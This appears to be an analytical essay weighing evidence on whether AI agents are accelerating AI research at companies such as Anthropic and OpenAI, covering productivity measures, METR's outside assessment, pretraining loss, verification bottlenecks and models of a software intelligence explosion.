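Comparing gains between fields does not settle the question either. In *Hyperagents*, the score rose by 0.71 in paper review and only 0.18 in coding, although a paper's merit is much harder to verify than whether code passes its tests. Part of the gain in paper review came from learning the answer format. The loop also compared each prediction with a recorded decision, so it never had to judge a paper's merit. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the form of verification limits these loops more than the subject does.

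Changing the signal while keeping the task the same is more informative. In Chen and colleagues' Mirror Loop experiment, models criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. After a single verification step in the third round, the answers began to change more again. This supports ranking a model's own opinion low, although a bigger change isn't always a better one.

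SelfSearch's agents improved without task grades, but they could still get feedback from running a program, because they could run their tools and test their edits. The result is therefore consistent with the ranking. It suggests that a capable model can learn from errors in its own work without grades on the tasks it will later perform.

A self-improving system can fail even when its results are verified reliably. In one case from the survey, a model trained on code with a trustworthy pass-or-fail signal improved at first, then collapsed during the same run, sometimes to a success rate near zero. Chen and colleagues also warn that a loop can keep improving at a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. The loop's own measurements don't reveal this because they only track progress toward that goal.

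The most reliable kind of check isn't available for the most important decision in these systems, which is whether to replace an agent with its rewritten version. A proof checker can confirm that an agent's proof is correct, but it can't confirm that the rewritten agent will prove more theorems than the old one. Someone has to run both agents on enough problems to tell them apart, and smaller improvements take more problems to detect.

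## Measuring whether automation speeds up AI research

Researchers can compare two versions of an agent by running both, but a laboratory can't repeat the past year without its agents to find out how much they helped. It has to infer their effect from things it can count, and the things that are easiest to count provide the weakest evidence of progress.

The amount of code written is the least direct measure of AI research progress. More direct measures are, in order, the number of experiments run, the tasks that agents complete and the changes that reviewers accept. The most direct is how much more capable models become for a given amount of time and computation. An increase in one measure can fail to produce an increase in the next, because much of the new code may be for uninformative experiments, and reviewers may reject work that an agent reported as finished.

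Gains in model capability are the closest measure of whether automation speeds up AI research, but also the slowest. As METR points out, nobody can observe a gain until a model has it, and researchers then have to separate the effect of AI from those of human research and extra computation. A laboratory that wants an early warning has to use weaker measures as well.

### Code written

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own programs in May 2026 and over 90% in September. This share alone doesn't show that anything is faster, since a company could reach 100% and produce no more software than before.

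The amount of code per person is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality. In an October securities filing, it put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level. The company may have averaged across engineers differently for the two figures, but it is hard to believe that engineers became more than five times as productive in three months.

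When automation makes code easier to produce, people also do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so counting them as four years of progress would exaggerate their value.

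Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implies about research. He argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. One common assumption is that research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, weighted by the share of time each takes:

research output = code<sup>*a*</sup> × other work<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

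Here *a* is the share of working time that goes into code. If that share is a third and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives twice as much research (8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2). The table shows how much the result depends on *a*.

| Share of time spent on code | Research output with 8 times the code | Research output with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
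| One third | 2.0 times | 3.6 times |
| One tenth | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

A large increase in code can therefore accompany a small increase in research. Kwa still treats the eightfold figure as evidence of a substantial speedup, and his estimate is a minimum. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One objection is that a team may use easily produced code to test more ideas without finding good ones more often. The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double the output of both. Most of the extra code in an eightfold increase would then contribute little to research.

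### Agent hours and experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. The figure is agents' running time converted into eight-hour days, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, so 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of running time. Several agents can spend those hours on the same problem, and an agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to the total as one that succeeds over the same hours. A model that did the same work in less time would lower the figure.

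Spending on AI has similar problems as a measure. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 a day in October. This shows that researchers find agents worth using, but they don't pay list prices, and an agent that needs three attempts at a task costs more than one that succeeds on the first.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research because each experiment can produce evidence. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Codex use grew as the number rose, but the company's computing power also grew a lot. With twice as many processors, researchers could run twice as many experiments without any help from agents.

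The number of experiments also depends on decisions unrelated to researchers' productivity. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its strongest models, called Astra, for security reasons. Over the next week, the computation allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives scores, fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total use of computation barely changed, but the company may learn less about its next model from experiments on weaker ones.

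Agents also make it easy to run experiments of little value. In Prime Intellect's speedrun test, about 10,000 runs produced a lead of only 60 steps.

### Tasks completed

A completed task is better evidence, because the agent has to produce something a researcher asked for. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that, without help, its agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, compared with 23% in March. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take. The success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

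Tasks that agents complete with help can also look like automated work. In the six months to August, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and if they delegate harder ones as agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while the agents become more useful.

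How much time an agent saves at a given success rate depends on how long it takes to find its failures. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and it completes 46 of them, the October success rate. If a researcher spends half an hour checking each result and then does the failed tasks by hand, the work takes 50 + 162 = 212 hours instead of 300, so it is about 1.4 times as fast. At the March success rate of 23%, it would take 281 hours, a saving of only 19. If each check takes longer than about 83 minutes, using even the October agent is slower than doing all the tasks by hand.

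Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real research. On OpenAI's own tasks, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts would predict. Benchmarks favor tasks that a program can grade, and these tend to be tidier than a researcher's daily work. The comparison is a fair warning about forecasts, but it covers only four months, and researchers may have been giving agents harder work by October.

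Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But on the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already spent two years optimizing, the best model in METR's test gained only about 1.5%. A large gain on untuned code is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can improve a laboratory's carefully tuned training program.

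### Choosing the right experiment

Faster execution helps less if people still have to decide what to try. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of what agents write. The ability to choose promising experiments, which researchers call research taste, is harder to test than coding because the right choice often becomes clear only afterwards.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of it in *TasteVal*. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, people or models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everything, to separate judgment from coding skill. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, meaning it needed less than half as much for comparable progress. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a roughly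 tenfold increase by October 2026.

This result bears more directly on research speed than the other evidence on tasks, because choosing better experiments lets researchers learn more from the same processors, while writing code faster doesn't ease a shortage of them. But it covers only eight tasks, and the experts were recruited to work on problems someone else had chosen. It doesn't show whether a model would choose good problems for a laboratory to spend a year on.

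Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in research, using 129 real sessions in which a person had chosen poorly. It showed models only the work up to that choice and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the person's choice. The suggestion from the best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and that from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had been poor, the 64% figure doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than its researchers. The increase from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, since the models were tested on the same moments.

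Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's models provided the ratings behind this estimate, so it would be too high if they share a tendency to overrate a model's contribution.

### How much faster people think they are

A randomized trial that METR ran in 2025 gives good reason to doubt that researchers can tell how much AI helps them, so asking them may be unreliable even though it would avoid many of these problems. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but it had increased it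 by 19%.

The result shows that developers can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. They may notice the time they save on typing more than the time they spend correcting the AI's output. Those tools date from early 2025, so the result doesn't show that today's agents slow anyone down.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey at the company, criticized its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and gave the answers little weight. By October, employees answering informal polls on Slack put the speedup from the latest model as high as 12 times. Even if employees were right about their own work, the company could gain much less, because they might all be waiting for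 the same reviewers or processors.

### Whether reviewers accept the work

Once agents write code faster than people can review it, the number of accepted changes becomes more informative than the number of proposed ones. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied what happened inside companies when developers adopted AI. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports these changes:

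| Measure | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Reviewer comments per pull request | +35% |
| Time to review and merge | from 7.03 to 10.48 days (+49%) |
| Completed software | no statistically significant increase |

The review queue probably grew by a larger percentage than either the number of pull requests or the waiting time. The average number in review equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the average wait in days. If 100 arrived a day before, with a wait of 7.03 days, about 703 would have been in review. With 123 a day and a wait of 10.48 days, there would be about 1,289, or 83% more. Reviewers would also write about 66% more comments in total.

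Chen and Stratton conclude that review has become the bottleneck and absorbs the gains from faster coding. A modest increase in finished software could be real without being statistically significant, especially since finished software is harder to count than lines of code. But an increase as large as the one in code would have been easier to detect, and the longer reviews are a plausible reason it is missing.

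A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), compared successive generations of coding tools and also found smaller gains in releasing software than in writing code. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), the study followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that autonomous agents increased commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Each release therefore involved, on average, more than twice as many commits as before. The 30% increase in releases is still a real gain, although it doesn't measure their quality or importance.

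*Beyond Code Generation* proposes counting a change as output only after it has passed the review, testing and security checks that apply to it. It also cites a figure from Google that a developer spends about an hour actively guiding each change through review. At that rate, a developer who used agents to submit eight changes a day would spend the whole working day guiding them, not counting the reviewers' time.

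Other accounts also describe work shifting from writing code to checking it. An engineering director for Claude Code, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, said in June that writing code rarely slowed her team down anymore, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks. Of the 20 people building coding agents who were interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), 18 used such agents themselves, and one said effort had moved from writing code to reviewing it. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data in which heavy AI users produced about four times as much code but delivered only around 12% more value. The company that collected the data warned that part of the 12% gain might be due to stronger developers using AI more.

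Anthropic expects the same problem in AI research. It predicts that once AI-written code is as good as human code, people will stop writing code and only review it, and that human review will limit AI development if reviewers can't keep up with Claude. Anthropic's automated reviewer can do part of the reviewing, but it is less independent than a person when Claude also wrote the code.

Test pass rates overstate how much of an agent's code is ready to use. In a March 2026 study summarized in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent agents that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks would produce a usable change on only about 40%. The agents could not revise their first attempts after feedback, as a person normally would, so some of the rejected changes may have needed only small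 corrections.

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades code changes directly on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. On that evidence, about half the changes the best agents produce would still be rejected or need rework, although the share depends on how hard the tasks are.

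Accepted code changes can still cause problems later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes from five coding agents in popular projects and found large differences in how often developers undid them. Against the same baseline, the odds ratio for a change being undone was 0.50 for the best agent and 1.31 for the worst. If developers undid 2% of baseline changes, they would undo about 1% of the best agent's changes and 2.6% of the worst agent's. Agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones. That finding is compatible with METR's result, because reviewers had already rejected the weakest changes and people may give agents simple, well-defined jobs.

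The acceptance rate can also change because reviewers behave differently. A tired reviewer may approve more, or an organization may decide to review fewer submissions. In October 2026, Google paused most submissions to its bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A drop in accepted reports after such a pause wouldn't mean that AI had become worse at finding bugs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

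The best evidence on the last measure, growth in capability, comes from METR, an outside group that worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to the company's private data. According to the passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff examined training records, benchmark scores of unreleased models, counts of code and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 people.

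METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It reports that its team disagreed about how to read the evidence, and that most but not all of those on the project reached this conclusion.

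The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times. The new figure is higher because METR included more recent, unreleased models.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but calls this estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the company's pace has doubled, an 80% share means that without AI it would be advancing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times the old one, AI has added about a quarter of the old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI contributed mostly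 by assisting researchers and less by working independently.

METR considered the employees' 12-fold estimates very weak evidence. It saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computation would prevent further progress over the next year, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say that its conclusions depended on hidden evidence, but not what that evidence was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, acknowledging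 that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster.

The conclusion is still much better evidence than a company's own statement, because METR saw the private data and was free to disagree. It did disagree on one point, because it thought Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

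Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On November 10, the company said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. METR's estimate, by contrast, concerns the pace in October.

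The index could overstate or understate any speedup. It relies on tasks with checkable answers, where models may be improving faster than in ordinary work. Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speedup. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated improvements in practical use.

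### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from using more computation to train models. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling total progress means going from two units to four. If computation still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

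Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so without extra computation, the work needed grows as the square of the speedup. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra suggests that research work might now need to speed up about tenfold.

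Kwa estimates researchers' productivity from the code they write, while Cotra works backward from the models' progress. Kwa's estimate of at least twofold is consistent with Cotra's tenfold, especially since Kwa uses figures from the second quarter and Cotra uses figures from October. But both estimates depend on assumptions that nobody has measured well. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds of discovery instead of half, Cotra's range would fall from 4–9 to about 3–5. Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold estimates from Anthropic staff, but those are such weak evidence that the agreement adds little support.

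### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The loss at the end of this stage doesn't depend on which benchmarks are popular, so researchers can compare models built years apart. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's main models since 2022, measured on part of its code that the models had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has recently fallen below 0.8.

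Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast, because the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and has produced much of the progress since 2024. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) raises this objection and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures for several OpenAI models that show the problem.

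| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scores below both o1 and o3 even though it has the lowest loss. So OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 while the loss hardly changed. The slow first line understates progress in that period, so comparing the two lines overstates how much overall progress has accelerated.

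The measurements may have other faults. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi relays concerns that the change may partly be an artifact, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that uses them can have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the same text equally well. But the tokenization changed with GPT-4o, so it can't easily explain a break in February 2026. Some of the text is also inherently unpredictable. Nobody knows how much, so nobody knows how low the loss can go or how much a given reduction is worth near that limit.

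OpenAI also published the losses without the computation used to reach them. If a company uses ten times as much computation for training, the loss can fall even if its methods haven't improved. To measure research progress, outsiders would need to know how much computation an older and a newer method each require to reach the same loss.

### Other explanations for the speedup

More computation is the simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Kaplan has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, and many used far fewer. That figure doesn't show how fast training computation was growing, so METR's inspection of the private records is better evidence. More computation for experiments could still have helped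 researchers find improvements faster. OpenAI names investment in computation as one of the main causes of the drop in loss there.

OpenAI says the other main cause was long-term research. It gives automation a smaller role, although AI has contributed to the design of the most recent models. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that long-term research explains the timing. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years before solving the problem in early 2026. Two years of ordinary human research and a reserve of unused computation would then have taken effect together. The loss would fall quickly for a while, then more slowly once the backlog ran out. This account fits both the break in February and OpenAI's explanation, so the loss curve is weak evidence that AI has accelerated research.

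Anthropic may have had a similar jump with Mythos Preview, an unexpectedly strong model released in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the researchers behind the main advances and concluded that they had little help from the AI models available at the time, though it could not publish the details. Larger training runs may also have contributed. A single strong model can raise the measured rate of progress for months, especially when the record includes few models.

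A third explanation concerns reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The research organization Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time these models appeared. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The rate of improvement has therefore roughly doubled once at each company, and Anthropic's may have doubled later simply because the same training methods arrived there later.

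This is a serious challenge to METR's attribution, because few people credit coding agents, which were too weak at the time, with the 2024 acceleration. It also fits METR's concern that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. It doesn't show that AI contributed nothing, since agents could have helped Anthropic catch up. It also can't account for evidence that METR saw but could not publish.

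The explanations lead to different expectations for the next year. If Anthropic's gain came from adopting reasoning methods late, its progress should continue at roughly the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI's help is the main cause and keeps growing, the rate should rise again with each generation of models, unless the remaining ideas become harder to find just as quickly. METR mentions recent increases in some growth rates, which would favor the second explanation, but their size and duration aren't public.

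The choice of benchmark matters for any such test. Epoch AI also looked for the 2024 acceleration in four different measures. It found no acceleration in the one that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a kind of task that training had not focused on. An acceleration that appears only on the tasks a company trains for may reflect where the company has put its effort more than how fast its research is going.

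A laboratory could get more direct evidence by copying the design of METR's 2025 trial. It could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams using its newest agents or teams limited to a model from the previous year, give both the same computation, and judge the results without knowing which team produced them. Using the older model would slow the second group down. Both groups would still inherit code and findings that the newest agents had helped to produce, so the trial would measure what a better agent adds to a project now and leave out AI's earlier contributions to the tools and models they start with.

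## Forecasting progress when verification takes time

Measurements of the past year show how much AI has already sped up research. A forecast also has to account for what will limit research once AI has made parts of it much faster, and verification will probably be one such limit. The simplest forecast starts with a single development cycle. It can then include the damage from faults that verification misses and the effect of each cycle on the speed of the next.

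### The bottleneck in one cycle

Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of each development cycle on production, such as writing code and training models, and 40% on verification. If production becomes *p* times as fast and verification *v* times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.6/*p* + 0.4/*v*)

| Production | Verification | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | Unchanged | 2.2 times as fast |
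| 20 times as fast | Unchanged | 2.3 times as fast |
| Instant | Unchanged | 2.5 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | Twice as fast | 3.8 times as fast |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Once production is 10 times as fast, verification takes up 87% of the shortened cycle. Doubling production speed from there would save less than 7% of the remaining time, while doubling verification speed would save 43%.

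Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck. Employees also came up with more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

The formula can overstate the gain because faster production can lengthen verification. In the companies that Chen and Stratton studied, review took 49% longer after developers adopted AI. With that increase, the cycle in the example would be only 1.5 times as fast.

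The formula also assumes that each stage waits for the one before. Suppose a component takes six days to produce and four to verify. If separate people do the two jobs, developers can start the next component while reviewers check the last one, so the team finishes a component every six days. If production becomes 10 times as fast, review becomes the slower stage and the team finishes a component every four days, again 1.5 times the old rate. A second set of reviewers would raise that to three times.

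### What skipping verification costs

A laboratory could skip verification, which would make the cycle in the example almost 17 times as fast as the original. Suppose its system has 1,000 essential components, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal defect. The whole system then works with probability 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If verification lowers each component's chance of a fatal defect to 0.01%, the system works about 90% of the time.

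On average, the unverified system contains 1 fatal defect and the verified system contains 0.1. If verifying each component takes the laboratory an hour, it takes 1,000 hours to avoid an average of 0.9 defects. That is worthwhile if dealing with a defect later would take more than about 1,100 hours. If ten projects share the components and the verification results, each project's share of the work is 100 hours, and the threshold falls to about 110 hours.

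These odds improve when defects can be repaired. Some defects stop a program immediately with an error that identifies the faulty line, so it can be sensible to run the program and fix whatever breaks. If monitoring catches nine in ten defects before they do harm, the unverified system also works about 90% of the time. Skipping verification is most dangerous when faults stay hidden, as with a backdoor or a gap in the training data.

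Redundancy can also help. If the laboratory has two versions of every component and needs only one to work, the system would work 99.9% of the time when the two versions fail independently, but only 61% of the time when their failures have a correlation of 0.5. An exact copy protects against a broken machine but not against a bug, because both copies contain the bug.

Hidden defects also build up when each system inherits from the last. If every generation adds 1,000 unverified components, the chance that five generations contain no fatal defect is about 0.7%, compared with 61% if the components are verified. A forecast that counts only the time saved by skipping verification therefore leaves out the time needed to find and remove the defects later.

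### From one cycle to a rate of growth

A faster cycle raises the pace of progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, the results of each cycle have to speed up the next by more than enough to make up for harder problems. Economists describe this with an equation for software efficiency, *A*, which is how much a given amount of computation achieves:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

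*E* is effective research effort, which counts people and AI systems by how much research they can do. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures "fishing out", or how much harder ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

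The equation comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. The best-known evidence for fishing out is a 2020 paper by Jones, Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom's team found similar falls in research productivity in farming and medicine.

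The chip industry had to recruit its extra researchers, but an AI laboratory might not have to, because more efficient software lets it run more AI researchers on the same processors. If AI did all the research, *E* would rise in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate would be proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Growth would accelerate if λ were larger than β and slow down if λ were smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*, so the threshold is *r* = 1.

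*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes 10 times as fast after about a year and a half.

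That calculation assumes that only ideas limit research. If human reviewers must verify every result before anyone can build on it, effective effort stops growing once they are fully occupied. The table compares three cases with the same λ, β and starting pace.

| Doubling of efficiency | Effort always grows with *A* | Effort stops growing after the third doubling | Effort never grows |
|---|---|---|---|
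| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.4 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 3.4 months | 15 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 2.6 months | 30 months |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 3.3 months | 61 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 6.7 months | 122 months |

The pace of progress would look the same in the first two cases for the first three doublings, but the difference would show earlier in the reviewers' workload. A forecaster who extended the trend from those first ten months would expect the fifth doubling to take a quarter of the time it took with fixed review.

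### How far to trust the estimates

The evidence on *r* is weak. Two of the three 90% intervals from Ho and Whitfill include values below 1, at which progress would slow, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill describe the data on research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. They estimated research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, an estimate that is wrong if people in neighboring fields also contributed.

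The average λ of 1.40 also looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the figure below 2. Computation was probably growing at the same time, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from more processors. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make *r* too high. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make *r* too low. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the table.

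Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether today's AI already helps research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They assume that software efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, both roughly tripling each year. Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For acceleration to sustain itself, that gain must raise research effort by about the same factor of 2.7, or roughly 15% per point.

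The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If research is now four times as productive as it was then, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required research to become roughly 10 times as productive. The 9% is probably too high, because it rests on the staff's own estimates. But the gain per point has probably been rising, because each new generation of models has helped researchers more than the last. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's writers say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

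These results don't conflict with the estimates of *r*. Cunningham and colleagues describe research that people still direct, while the 18-month calculation applies only once AI can do all the research.

### The case for a software-driven acceleration

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most detailed case that better software alone could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It starts with the number of AI researchers a laboratory could run. In a similar calculation, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day's research takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, compared with the few thousand people at the leading companies. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. All these figures assume that an expert-level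 model would take no more computation to run than today's models.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that such a workforce would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further. If β stays at 1.01, an *r* of 1.2 means each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. Progress would then take about two and a half years to become 10 times as fast, instead of a year and a half.

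A reader of the LessWrong version of the paper worried that its formal presentation would make crude estimates look like evidence. The range for *r* supports that criticism, because it allows for both an acceleration that ends quickly and an extreme one. But the claim about the initial jump doesn't depend on *r*. Even if progress slowed steadily after an eightfold jump, several years' worth of advances could arrive within a year.

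### Whether computation sets the limit

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share the same processors for their experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. If researchers already have more ideas than the processors can test, adding researchers will mostly increase the number of untested ideas.

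In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that better algorithms also make experiments more efficient. A lab that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same processors.

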